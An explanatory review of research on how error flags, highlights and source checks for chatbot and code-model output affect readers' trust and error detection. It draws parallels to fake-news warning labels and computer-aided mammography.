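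In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) describe an interface that checks a chatbot's answers against a set of scientific papers. They tested how well it finds the claims in a text, and it recovered 62% of the reference claims in one test set and 88% in another. They attribute the lower figure partly to poor reference claims, which an older model had written. They did not measure how often the system's verdicts on answers are right. A true statement in an answer can look unsupported if the system missed the matching claim in the paper.

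### What a search can catch and what it gets wrong

Even if every sampled answer credits Gustave Eiffel with the first sketch of the Eiffel Tower, a search can find a history that credits Koechlin. Searching also makes it easier to catch out-of-date claims, such as one that lists a footballer's former club as his current one, because it can find news from after the model's training.

But much of models' training data comes from the web, so a mistake that is common in training data is often common in search results too. Many pages loosely credit Eiffel with designing the tower. A checker that retrieves three of them may mark the sketch claim as supported, which makes a false claim look confirmed to the reader.

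The comparison can fail even when the search finds the right passage. PaperTrail checks the evidence in an answer by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in content, and marks evidence that scores below 0.55 as potentially unsupported. The score reflects whether two texts share a topic more than whether a claim is true. If the source said "The Chrysler Building passed the tower in 1930", the false claim "The Empire State Building passed the tower in 1930" would probably score as very similar and go unmarked. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose a permissive threshold after trials on five examples, to avoid tiring readers with alerts.

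Treating "not found" as "false" causes the opposite problem, because many of the flags then fall on true claims, as the finance audit by Zhou and colleagues showed. Claims about obscure subjects get the most flags, whether or not they are wrong, because a search can confirm or refute fewer of them. Small collections of documents make this worse. Martin-Boyle and colleagues concede that PaperTrail's users cannot easily tell whether an unsupported claim is wrong or the papers just don't cover it.

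### Google's double-check button

Google added a retrieval check to its public chatbot, Bard, on September 19, 2023, as a "double-check" button, and extended it to most of Bard's languages in February 2024, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026). Bard was renamed Gemini a week later. The check ran only when a user clicked the button under an answer. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an example for its design guidelines, lists the messages that appeared while the user waited, from "Searching on Google" to "Check completed". Some statements in the answer then turned green or orange. Users who saw no reason to doubt an answer, and so didn't click the button, never saw these colours.

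In a help article from May 2024, Google explained the colours:

| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Google Search found content that is likely similar to the statement |
| Orange | Google Search found content that is likely different, or found no relevant content |
| None | There is not enough information to evaluate the statement, or the statement is not meant to convey a fact |

Green means only that a similar statement exists somewhere on the web, not that Gemini's statement is true. Gemini may not have used the linked page to write the answer. Orange can mean either "contradicted" or "not found", so readers have to click to learn which applies. In May 2025, Google still told users that the button showed which statements were "corroborated or contradicted on the web". A user relying on that description would take every orange statement as contradicted, even if the search had found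 nothing.

The missing highlight is the easiest to misread. In the 20-claim example, an unmarked claim was safer than average because the method had scored every claim. When the method could not evaluate a claim, the missing mark gives the reader no reason to trust the claim more than before. Google's button also skipped code, some tables and any answer that drew on extensions, which connected Gemini to other services. If an answer listed a dozen prices in a skipped table, none would be marked, and a reader could easily assume that all twelve had been checked.

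It is unclear whether Gemini's double-check button still exists in late 2026. By October 23, Google had turned its help article on the button into *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which mentions neither double-checking nor colours. It describes a Sources button that opens a panel of related links, when there are any. On November 25, Google's help index still had a section headed "Double-check, modify, or share responses", but the section no longer listed an article on double-checking. The release notes from September 2025 to July 2026 list no removal. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes the button in the present tense, with red in place of orange.

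The rewritten help article is probably the better evidence, since the researchers may be describing an earlier version. If so, Google has replaced verdicts on individual statements with links, and readers have to work out which statements need checking.

### Passages or a verdict

Showing readers the evidence for a claim can affect them very differently from showing them a verdict on it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a table of details that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. Each person judged 15 of these answers, about 30% of which the researchers had made wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last saw an explanation written by a language model. No answer carried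 a flag, so the study measures how well people check a claim once they look at the supporting material.

The first two columns of figures show how each group treated wrong and right answers, calculated from the published share of answers the group accepted and the share it judged correctly.

| Supporting material | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | All answers judged correctly | Seconds per correct judgement |
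|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Written explanation | 40% | 2% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with explanations caught about half as many errors as the others. They were no less sure of their judgements, and they gave higher trust ratings to the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among people with the article and 4.3 among those with the paragraphs).

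The researchers' prompt told the model to justify why each answer was appropriate, including the wrong ones, although the model sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect. But participants heard that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The result therefore shows how persuasive a wrong verdict can be, but not how often an honest, well-designed checker would mislead people.

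The group with paragraphs made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting about one right answer in six. It accepted fewer answers than the group with the full article, but the gap was clear only for lists and summaries, whose evidence may be spread over the whole text. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it. If so, readers themselves treat "not found" as "false", and showing them passages doesn't solve the problem.

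Which kind of help looks best depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, and each group had caught errors and rejected right answers at the same rates as it did in the study, the explanation group would have judged about 95% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for the article group and 84% for the paragraph group. But the explanation group would still have missed most of the errors, so the paragraphs would be the better choice for a reader who needs to find the rare serious mistake.

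The study also probably overstates how much people check, because the researchers discarded articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting material and replaced participants who did this repeatedly.

### When every mark is correct

Law and colleagues tested the opposite case, a checker that never errs. In their system, users ask a chatbot about their own records of visits to a website, and those records are the sources. When the chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile visitors abandoned their carts, the reader can hover over the figure to see how the system calculated it, including which visits it selected and which two percentages it subtracted. A second version checks claims that the user types in, marking correct ones blue and incorrect ones red.

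The researchers ran two experiments, each with 90 people who had some experience of data analysis. Participants rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw no explanation, a third saw the computer code behind the statements, and a third saw a panel showing the steps of the analysis.

All ten statements in the first experiment were true. Their average rating was 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the panel. In the second experiment, the researchers made four of the ten statements false. In one, the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the correct figure was 1,844 times. Another applied the percentage for visitors of all ages to visitors aged 45 to 70. People who had the panel saw each false claim and the conflicting step in the analysis in red.

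| What participants saw | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without help, people rated the false statements a little higher than the true ones. With the panel, they rated the true statements about five points higher than the false ones, on a six-point range. Code raised ratings of true statements almost as much as the panel did, but left people undecided about the false ones. The panel therefore outperformed code mainly in exposing errors, and the difference on true statements was not statistically significant.

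The experiment can't show whether people weighed the evidence or just followed the colour, because nobody saw red marks without the panel, or the panel without red marks on the errors. Every error had a red mark and no true statement did, so a participant who went by colour alone would have been right every time. Since no errors were left unmarked, the study also couldn't measure over-trust in unmarked false claims. Participants only rated statements, and Law and colleagues point out that someone who sees that a claim is wrong may still not know how to correct it.

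Participants also rated how reliable the chatbot's facts were overall, on the same −3 to +3 scale. In the experiment with false statements, the average rating was 0.77 with the panel, 1.37 with no explanation and 1.80 with code. Only the difference between the panel and code was significant. Since 40% of the statements were false, the panel group's rating was the most realistic, although it still leaned towards reliable.

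Together with the data-extraction study, these results suggest that people tend to go along with a checker whether it is right or wrong. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks and measures, but it implies that the accuracy of a retrieval check matters more than how convincingly the interface presents it. The marks in this experiment were perfectly accurate, which no product can match.

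### PaperTrail: lower trust, similar edits

Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied a task closer to real work, with a checker that could be wrong. The 26 participants were NASA researchers and engineers, most of whom used language models daily or weekly. Each did two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that showed the source text behind highlighted sentences. The order of the interfaces varied. In each task, participants had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI-written draft about four papers on Mars exploration, and they could question a chatbot about the papers.

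PaperTrail breaks both the papers and the chatbot's answers into claims and matches them. Clicking on a claim in an answer brings up the matching claim from a paper, if there is one. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. Teal cards list the papers' relevant claims that appear in the answer, and red cards list those it leaves out, which flags on an answer cannot mark.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail | p-value |
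|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |

Trust fell by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44). Reliance and confidence did not change significantly, but with 26 people, the study could have missed a real change. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that reliance could have risen or fallen by 0.1.

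Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations for why people who trusted the model less did not edit more. One is that learning a complicated interface took attention away from the writing. The usability ratings fit this explanation, and participants complained of clutter and slow responses. An answer with its annotations took around 90 seconds on average, although answers to the suggested questions were ready in advance. The workload ratings do not fit the explanation, because they were almost identical for the two interfaces.

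Time pressure is a better-supported explanation. More than half of the participants mentioned it, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". But participants got the same guidance on time with both interfaces, so time pressure explains a gap between them only if PaperTrail took longer to use.

The trust scores give little support to another suggestion, that PaperTrail raised some people's trust and lowered others', so that opposite changes in editing cancelled out. That should have spread the scores out, but their standard deviation barely changed (1.22 against 1.24). The spread in reliance did grow, from 0.21 to 0.29, so people may have differed more in how they edited. But if their editing had followed their trust, those who trusted the model more would still have kept more of the draft. The correlation between trust and the amount kept was 0.57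 with the ordinary interface and 0.06 with PaperTrail. It seems more likely that editing stopped depending on trust, although in a sample this small the difference between the correlations is only borderline significant.

The researchers also suggest that people trusted the transparent interface even as they grew wary of the model, and left text unchanged because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of problems. This would be over-trust in unmarked text, but the study cannot test it because the trust questions covered only the language model and nobody recorded why participants left a sentence unchanged.

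A simpler explanation is that PaperTrail marked the chatbot's answers, while the reliance score measured changes to the draft, which had no marks. To act on a doubt about an answer, a participant had to work out which sentence of the draft it affected and then rewrite that sentence. One participant asked questions to verify the responses but made no edits, and so counted as fully reliant on the draft, however carefully they checked.

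The reliance score is also a poor measure of accuracy because it is based on how many words a person added, removed or replaced. Correcting one false crew size in a 300-word draft hardly changes the score, while deleting a true paragraph changes it a lot. Nobody counted the false claims in the drafts or judged the quality of the edited texts. PaperTrail may have helped people find errors without changing how much they rewrote, or it may have made them suspicious of a model that was mostly right.

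## Coloured numbers in a search assistant: the Microsoft experiment

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at Microsoft Research. The task was much simpler than the one in the PaperTrail study, and each decision had a right answer. Participants were asked to imagine running a delivery service in a city and to choose between two SUVs. The better car had more cargo space for its length, measured with the seats folded down. The researchers ran both experiments in spring 2023 and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

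The first experiment, with 90 people, had no flags. One group used a search engine that returned links, and the other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences without sources. Each person made five choices. On the first four, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and people using the GPT-3.5 tool took about half as long. For the fifth, the researchers picked a car that the model tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. On that choice, 47% of the people using the GPT-3.5 tool were correct, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

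The model tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up. Autoblog's specifications page, *2020 Toyota 4Runner SR5 4dr 4x2*, lists the car's length as 190.2 inches and its cargo space as 47.2 cubic feet with the seats up and 89.7 with them down. The correct ratio of cargo space to length is therefore 0.472, but the seats-up figure gives 0.248, which made the better car of the pair look like the worse one.

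Of the 51 people with the model, 30 asked only one question about this pair. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The other seven got a right answer and chose the right car. Nobody in the group asked again about a measurement after getting a wrong answer, even though the figure was abnormally small for such a large car, as an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), points out. The two groups rated the reliability of their results almost equally, so people with the model were probably unaware of the error.

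### How a token probability becomes a red number

In the second experiment, the researchers coloured the numbers in the tool's answers according to token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Suppose that after "The 2020 Toyota 4Runner has a cargo space of", the model assigns "47" a probability of 45% and "89" a probability of 35%. The researchers had set the tool to always pick the most likely token, so it would write "47" even though that token had a probability below 50%.

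A number usually takes several tokens, and the researchers scored only one of them. For numbers above 1, they used the part before the decimal point, such as "47" in "47.2". For numbers below 1, they used the part after it, such as "248" in "0.248". The number appeared in red if that token's probability was 50% or less, and in green if it was higher. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes the answer, so adding the colours takes almost no extra computation.

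The drawback is that each probability depends on the text before it, including any mistakes. Once the model has written 47.2 and 190.2, a model that is good at arithmetic will divide them and give "248" a high probability. The wrong measurement could then be red while the wrong ratio, which decides the choice, is green. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that, in text generally, a claim can be false even when every token is likely given the ones before it.

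Token probabilities are also not always available. Spatharioti and colleagues had to switch from GPT-3.5 to the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide them for the newer model. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) lists OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies that later let programmers read these probabilities.

### What the colours changed

The 120 participants each made three choices with the GPT-3 tool. A control group saw plain text, another group saw red and green numbers, and the last saw only the red ones. The same question produced the same text in every group. On the first two choices, accuracy was high and similar across the groups. The third choice involved the 4Runner again. The tool's first answer was often wrong, and the two groups that saw colours saw the wrong numbers in red.

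| On the third choice | No colour | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose correctly | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Average number of queries | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

| After all three choices (1–5) | No colour | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the results | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Search experience | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Both kinds of colouring at least doubled accuracy, and both gains were statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group, the gap between 58% and 53% is about two people, so the experiment can't show whether adding green to red improves accuracy.

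The colours seem to have worked by getting people to ask again. In the control group, 19 people began both the second and the third task by asking for the full comparison. The tool gave all 19 the right answer on the second task and the wrong one on the third, but only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question in either task. In the two groups with colours, 5 of the 24 people who began the second task this way followed up (21%), compared with 15 of 31 on the third (48%). So people checked more when the tool was wrong, though this took some extra time, and about half of those who began the third task this way still did not follow up.

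None of the differences in the ratings was statistically significant. The reliability difference closest to significance was between red only and no colour (p = 0.06), so a small drop in trust is possible. The control group gave the highest reliability rating, although about three quarters of its members had just chosen the wrong car. Since people rated the results as a whole at the end, the ratings don't show whether anyone could tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one.

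The result depends heavily on how the researchers arranged the errors. They put the correct measurements into GPT-3's hidden instructions for every query except the first query of the third task. Until then, the numbers were mostly right and had high probabilities. The first answer of the third task often contained errors with low probabilities, which a flag based on token probability can catch. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an accurate flag, but not how accurate such flags are in practice.

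The hidden instructions also made checking unusually easy. From the second query of the third task, the tool had the correct measurements again, so asking it again was likely to produce the right answer. Without those instructions, the tool would have given the same answer to the same question every time, and might have repeated the mistake even when the question was reworded. Participants had no links to open, so they could check an answer only by going back to the tool.

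The study provides little evidence about over-trust in unmarked claims, because the errors on the hard task were meant to be red. Spatharioti and colleagues do not report what people did with false numbers that were green or had no colour. The study also had only one hard task, and the answers were short, with a handful of numbers that all bore on one decision, whereas a reader of a long answer with several flags has to decide which to check. GPT-3 was already an old model in 2023, but this matters more for how often a red mark would be correct than for how people respond to one.

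### When a low probability reflects wording

Token probability suits measurements because there are few ways to write 47.2. In ordinary prose, a low probability often reflects only a choice of wording, such as "footballer" or "football player". *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model's uncertainty about which kind of fact to mention next, which words to use for it, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact itself suggests an error.

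Suppose a biography reaches the words "Her father was a". The model gives "doctor" 40%, "physician" 25%, "lawyer" 5% and "keen" 30%, as in "a keen sailor". It writes "doctor", which would be red with a cut at 50%. But most of the doubt is about phrasing, or about whether to mention his job at all. Fadeeva and colleagues correct for this with a ratio:

> score = (probability of all options with the same meaning) / (probability of all options that state the same kind of fact)

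Here the score is (40 + 25) / (40 + 25 + 5), or about 93%, and "doctor" is no longer red. A small inference model sorts the options. An option that entails the original wording counts as having the same meaning, and one that contradicts it counts as the same kind of fact with a different value. All other options, such as "keen", are left out of the calculation. The score for a claim is the product of the scores of its words.

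This raised the AUROC on English biographies written by four models from 0.54–0.64 for raw probability to 0.58–0.71. Differences in wording therefore account for some of the false alarms, but removing those differences still leaves a weak signal.

Errors are also harder to flag in long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested two signals computed from token probabilities on the names, dates and citations in answers by two Llama models. With a threshold that marked 10% of the true items, the signals caught 50% to 86% of the false ones in short trivia answers, but only 20% to 36% in long answers. If a long text had 100 such items, 5 of them false, and the signals caught 30% of the false ones, the flags would mark an average of 1.5 false items and 9.5 true ones. A reader would have to check about seven flags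 to find one error, and most of the errors would be unmarked. The red numbers in the Microsoft experiment, by contrast, were near-perfect.

### Programmers and two kinds of highlight

An earlier study, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the choice of signal matters to people working with generated code. The researchers gave 30 programmers three short tasks with flawed solutions by Codex, an OpenAI model for code. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens with the lowest probabilities, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to change. To identify the tokens most likely to be changed, the researchers had six other programmers correct each solution and marked every token that at least four of them changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount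 of code, 205 and 203 characters.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people kept | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| The same tokens, when not highlighted | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlights based on probability had no measurable benefit. They barely changed whether people kept a token, and one programmer found them too numerous to be useful. Highlights on likely edits made people noticeably more willing to change the marked code, and people finished faster with them than with the probability highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The time limit cut off 70% of attempts with no highlights or with probability highlights, which makes all of these scores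 harder to interpret.

The marked code explains most of this. Low probabilities tended to fall where the model had a free choice, such as the name of a new variable or the start of a new block. In one task, the low-probability highlights missed a keyword that does not exist in Python and a wrong function name, but marked the correct word "def". In another, the highlights for likely edits marked only one character, a stray "0" that needed deleting.

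Those highlights are a best case, since they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A product would have to predict edits to code nobody has seen. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tried this with larger sets of problems. Token probability was a poor guide to which lines needed changing, with an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o's code and 0.55 for a smaller Qwen model's. Probes trained on a model's hidden states reached 0.76 to 0.83, but fell to 0.55 to 0.78 on problem sets outside their training data.

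The data from Vasconcelos and colleagues show no sign that highlighting likely edits made people leave more of the unmarked code alone. People with highlights kept 87.1% of the unmarked tokens, while people without highlights kept 79.3% of all tokens. This gap is not evidence of over-trust, because the second figure includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked, and people often changed those anyway. Without those tokens, a rough calculation from the published averages gives about 87% for people without highlights too.

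In the interviews, however, several programmers said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". In the task with the stray "0", the code also left out a special case, and a highlight can't mark missing code. The tests didn't cover that case, so deleting the "0" was enough to pass them. Three of the nine people with highlights on likely edits submitted this incomplete version, compared with three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with highlights on likely edits submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those without highlights, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

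## Errors left unmarked: the Accenture and MIT field experiment

In 2024, researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture reported a field experiment in which they planted errors in a chatbot's text and deliberately left them unhighlighted. This let them test whether readers assume, as several of the programmers did, that unhighlighted text is fine. The researchers describe the experiment in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. In *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, Chakraborty (2024) reports that there were 140 participants. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, so neither account is independent of the project.

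The participants did business research for a living, and the task resembled their normal work. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text written by ChatGPT, along with the prompts that produced it, and could use as much or as little of the text as they liked. They could also consult any sources.

The researchers told participants that the highlights came from a hypothetical tool that Accenture might develop, and explained the colours.

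| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Purple | The text matches terms in the prompt, in internal databases and in public sources |
| Orange | The text may be untrue, so consider removing or replacing it |
| Blue, below the answer | The prompt contained this, but the answer left it out |
| None | The text falls into none of these categories |

One randomly chosen group saw all three colours (full friction), another saw only orange and blue (medium friction), and a control group saw plain text. "Friction" is the researchers' term for anything that makes a reader slow down. Algorithms and people together chose the highlights, so the experiment tests how professionals respond to partly hand-made marks. A fully automatic tool might do worse, and the article does not report how often the orange marks were right.

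### What the highlights changed

The control group missed 31% more errors than the two groups with highlights in the first task, and 10% more in the second. These are relative figures, and MIT Sloan Management Review does not give the rates behind them. A 31% difference could mean that the control group missed about 26% of the errors and the others 20%, or about 79% and 60%. The article also gives no significance test for the errors and doesn't explain why the gap shrank. The control group may have read more carefully the second time, or the second text may have contained different kinds of errors.

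| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | Not significant | 61% |

The gain on omissions is much larger, but people with highlights still missed about half of them, even though the blue list was meant to point them out. They may have thought some omissions too minor to matter, or the list may have been incomplete.

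Purple highlights, which marked text that was probably correct, made the work much slower, and the published figures show no benefit from them. The researchers therefore favour the version with only orange and blue highlights. That version's effect on time was not statistically significant, but with 140 people in three groups and tasks that normally take one to two hours, the study could have missed a moderate slowdown.

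The groups barely differed in how strongly they agreed that they were more aware of the types of errors to look for. Highlighting also had no significant effect on their stated trust in language models or willingness to use them. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* reports that Renée Richardson Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture on the study, sees a sign of overconfidence in the awareness ratings. But equal ratings don't show overconfidence. To show it, the researchers would have had to compare people's estimates of their own error detection with how many errors they found.

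### The missing result

The researchers planted the unhighlighted errors as attention checks. All three groups could catch them, but only two saw them next to highlighted text. If those two groups missed more of these errors than the control group did, the highlights had drawn attention away from plain text or made it look safe. The published account gives no separate figure for these errors, so it does not show whether this happened.

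The overall totals don't settle the question either. Suppose a text contains ten errors and the tool highlights seven. The invented figures below show two ways the control group could miss about 32% more errors than the groups that saw highlights, which is close to the real result for the first task.

| Average number of errors missed | Control | Highlights, no side effect | Highlights, plain text neglected |
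|---|---|---|---|
| 7 highlighted errors | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 unhighlighted errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| All 10 errors | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In the last column, readers miss 80% of the unhighlighted errors, compared with 50% in the control group, but the total still looks like a success. The example assumes that the published totals include the planted errors, which the article doesn't specify. If the totals exclude those errors, they contain no information about unhighlighted text.

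The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text on a similarity measure, so an unnoticed error had a good chance of ending up in the finished document.

### The implied truth effect

The best-known evidence that partial marking can raise belief in unmarked items comes from news headlines. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began attaching a "disputed" tag to stories that fact-checkers had judged false. Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post, so a story without a tag may be true or just unchecked. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether readers take a missing tag as a sign that a story is true.

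In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For about half of the participants, six of the false headlines carried Facebook's tag. The tag lowered the average rating of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised the ratings of untagged headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These changes are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. But each untagged headline's rating rose about a third as much as each tagged headline's rating fell, and a typical news feed has far more untagged headlines than tagged ones.

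The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, which was much harder to miss. In it, 1,568 people each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which ones they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and the third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones.

| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
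|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, people became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped ones, compared with 16.0% when true headlines had stamps too. However, adding "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

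Warnings can therefore increase overall belief in false headlines if too few of those headlines carry them. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that about a third of false headlines need warnings to avoid a net increase. Recalculating from their results gives about a quarter for the first experiment and about a third for the second. The token-probability signals that Obeso and colleagues tested caught around the same share of the false items in long chatbot answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because readers of chatbot answers may respond differently.

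### When extra trust is justified

David Rand, one of the study's authors, called the readers' inference "perfectly rational" in the MIT News article *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*. Pennycook and colleagues support this with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In the model, a reader starts with some belief that a headline is true, and has an idea of how often fact-checkers check headlines and how often they get one wrong. A missing warning should raise the reader's belief, whatever it was at the start.

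How much the absence of a warning should reassure a reader depends mainly on the share of headlines that fact-checkers examine. If they examine half of all headlines and make no mistakes, half of the false headlines and none of the true ones get a warning. The odds that an unmarked headline is false are then halved. If they examine only 2% of headlines, those odds fall by just 2%, so the absence of a warning should barely change the reader's judgment. The same rule applied in the 20-claim example.

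In the second experiment, half of the headlines were false. Once 12 of the 16 false ones had a stamp, only 4 of the 20 unstamped headlines were false, so a fully informed reader would have raised their estimate of the chance that an unstamped headline was true from 50% to 80%. Seen this way, the increase in sharing was a reasonable response that did harm when the headline was false. When "TRUE" stamps were added, 4 true and 4 false headlines remained unstamped. An unstamped headline again had a 50% chance of being true, so no extra trust was justified, and readers showed none.

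So the experiments show an implied truth effect but not over-trust. In the second experiment, the 38.3% who thought the unstamped headlines had been verified probably inferred too much, because the instructions had told them that some were unchecked. But a mistaken answer about the procedure doesn't show excessive belief in a particular headline, and the experiment measured willingness to share, which also depends on what friends will think.

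Claims in a chatbot's answer also differ from headlines because they all come from the same model. Headlines come from many publishers, so a warning on one is little evidence about the others. Several flags in one answer suggest that the model is unreliable on the subject, so a reader might reasonably trust the unmarked claims less. Whether this outweighs the implied truth effect probably depends on what readers expected before they saw the flags, and the headline experiments can't show which effect is larger.

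The full-highlighting group in the Accenture experiment resembled the group that saw both stamps. Purple highlighting separated text that matched a source from text that the tool had not classified, so an unhighlighted error stood out as unconfirmed. Without purple, the same error looked like correct text. Separate results for the planted errors could show whether the purple highlighting helped and whether it was worth the extra time.

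*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a tool that highlights fallacies in web texts, acknowledges that users may assume text without highlights has no problems. It considers reducing the highlights, rather than adding more, so that people first read without guidance, but they may then form an opinion early and resist correcting it.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Mammography offers evidence about how trained professionals use a tool that marks places to look at. A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast, and computer-aided detection software marks areas that might show cancer. A human reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when the software misses a cancer.

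Alberdi and colleagues started from a British trial in which 50 practitioners had read 180 cases with and without the software. On average, the software had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy patients they recalled. But it had failed to mark only about 16 of the cancers, too few to study its misses closely. They therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer, chosen so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers. In 11 of those 20 cases it marked only the wrong places, and in the other 9 it marked nothing.

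Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the software's marks. They did so badly that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software, to find out whether the cases themselves were hard.

| Correct decisions | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
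| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of the completely unmarked cancers as readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on the images. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it, still a large and statistically significant difference.

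The comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment, because the two studies had different readers, who were not randomly assigned to use the software. Those who used it also caught fewer of the cancers that it had marked correctly, where it should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that this group may have been less likely to recall patients in general. Their better results on healthy cases also fit this explanation. Differences between the readers may therefore explain part of the gap on unmarked cancers, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since the gap was 25 percentage points for cancers with no marks and only 9 for those with correct marks.

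*The message matters* cites several later experiments by other researchers in which readers also missed more cancers when the software failed to highlight them than when they had no software.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations that could also apply to chatbot answers. Readers may have searched an image less carefully when it had no marks, much as someone reading a chatbot answer might skim the unmarked claims. Or they may have noticed something suspicious and then dismissed it because the software had not marked it, much as someone might drop a doubt about an unmarked claim. The two problems might need different remedies.

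The mammography study also shows how justified trust can turn into over-trust. The readers had learned what to expect from the software in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two cancers that the software had not marked. The new set contained nine, and nobody had warned the readers. Only ten of them returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them seemed distracting.

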